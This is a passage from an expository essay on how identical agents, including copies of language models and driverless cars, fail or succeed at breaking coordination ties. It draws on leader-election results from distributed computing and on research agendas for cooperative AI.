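| | Both must choose the same option | One must ring and the other wait |
|---|---|---|
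| **Same labels and same random numbers** | Always succeed | Always fail |
| **Same labels, each tosses its own coin** | Succeed half the time | Succeed half the time |
| **Labels swapped for one copy, same random numbers** | Always fail | Always succeed |

Two copies of a language model rarely meet these conditions exactly, because they usually have different conversations in their context and use separate random numbers to sample their words. Their shared biases often help them make the same choice, as in the naming game, but don't help them take different roles.

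### Electing a leader among identical processors

Identical agents can fail to coordinate even when they can communicate as much as they like. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that n processors connected in a ring cannot elect a leader if they run the same program, have no names or numbers of their own, and make no random choices. Electing a leader means that exactly one processor ends by declaring that it is the leader and all the others declare that they are not.

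*Leader Election*, a textbook chapter, gives a short proof for processors that work in step:

1. At the start, all the processors are in the same state.
2. If they are in the same state at the start of a round, they all send the same messages.
3. Because everyone sends the same messages, everyone also receives the same messages.
4. They all do the same calculation with what they received, and finish the round in the same state.

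By induction, the processors always remain in the same state as one another, so if one declares itself leader, they all do. This holds however sophisticated the program is, however long it runs and however many messages it sends. The processors share a language perfectly and may even know how many of them there are, but communication does not help because each processor receives only messages identical to those it has just sent.

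This obstacle differs from the lack of a common language. Ann and Ben share a language and could always use it to agree on a station if one of them spoke first, but the processors' task is to choose who speaks first.

*Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, shows how processors that know the size of their ring can use independent random numbers to break symmetry. At first all *n* processors are active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number of active processors. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, and all the processors count the tokens that pass.

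- If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader.
- If there are several, only they remain active for the next phase.
- If there are none, the same processors try again.

With two processors, exactly one becomes a candidate half the time, so they need two phases on average. Two people tossing coins to decide how to pass each other on a narrow pavement also need two rounds on average. With three processors the average is about 2.17, and it approaches 2.44 as the ring grows. A thousand identical processors need only slightly more phases than two processors do, though each phase takes longer because the tokens have farther to travel. No fixed number of phases is guaranteed to be enough, but the probability that the process never ends is zero.

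Randomness does not always help. If the processors do not know how many they are, they cannot reliably tell a ring of six from a ring of three, as *Leader Election* explains. Each processor may happen to draw the same random numbers as the one opposite it, and each then sees what it would see in the smaller ring. Itai and Rodeh prove that processors can stop with the correct ring size if they already know it to within a factor of two. Without such a bound, no algorithm that stops can keep the probability of error below a fixed limit for every ring size.

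Unique identification numbers make the election easy. Each processor sends its number round the ring, passes on only numbers higher than any it has seen, and declares itself leader if its own number comes back.

An elected leader can then choose a station and tell the others, or set off for it. So identical agents can break any tie if they have independent randomness, a communication channel, enough time and a way to identify the leader's choice. They also need to run the same election program. Engineers can arrange that within one system, but strangers can't assume it.

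### How much of the problem remains

Capable agents can cope in a great many cases. If they share a language and can exchange a few messages, they can quickly settle almost any pure tie. Nobody gains by lying or holding out, which are the obstacles that make bargaining hard. Agents that cannot talk but can see each other and try again do nearly as well. With two options, if they toss coins until they match, they fail only once on average.

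How much a tie matters then depends on the consequences of that one miss. It hardly matters if two delivery robots lose a second, but two aircraft that turn towards each other may not get another attempt. Agents can sometimes gain time by taking a safe action. In Treutlein and colleagues' example of robots that must swerve left or right, the robots can also slow down, which may give each one time to see what the other is doing. But slowing down is not always possible, and the delays add up if agents must do it at every meeting.

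Two reports on cooperation between AI systems support this division. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, discusses common ground, bandwidth and delay as obstacles to communication between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that better language models will reduce failures caused by an inability to communicate. It adds that failures could persist where agents must decide in a split second or where communication requires too many resources.

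There is little evidence from systems in use. Nobody has established whether the driverless taxis in Miami Beach were stuck in a tie. The orbiter is a much clearer case of clashing conventions, though it involved human engineers and the two sides were not choosing at the same moment.

Greater capability supports some of the three premises more than others. It should make agents better at noticing ties, although the orbiter shows how easily competent people can miss one, and an agent that has only ever used one convention may not realise that there are others. It should also make them better at thinking of solutions. It does less to make a solution available, because that depends on having a channel, a common protocol and enough time. Faster agents can send more messages per second, but they may also have to act sooner. The models that gained nothing from higher reasoning settings suggest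 that more thinking can't make up for a missing channel.

Capable agents and their designers could do most of the coordinating before any encounter, by publishing standards, adding communication channels and agreeing on rules for handling clashes. This is probably the optimist's best reply. Such preparation works to the extent that everyone who may meet adopts the same rules.

Suppose one company numbers its cars and programs them so that, when two meet in a narrow street, the car with the lower number goes first. A rival company does the same, but lets the car with the higher number go first. Cars from the same fleet never block each other. When cars from different fleets meet, both read the numbers and apply their rules correctly, but they both drive forward if the first company's car has the lower number and both wait if it has the higher one.
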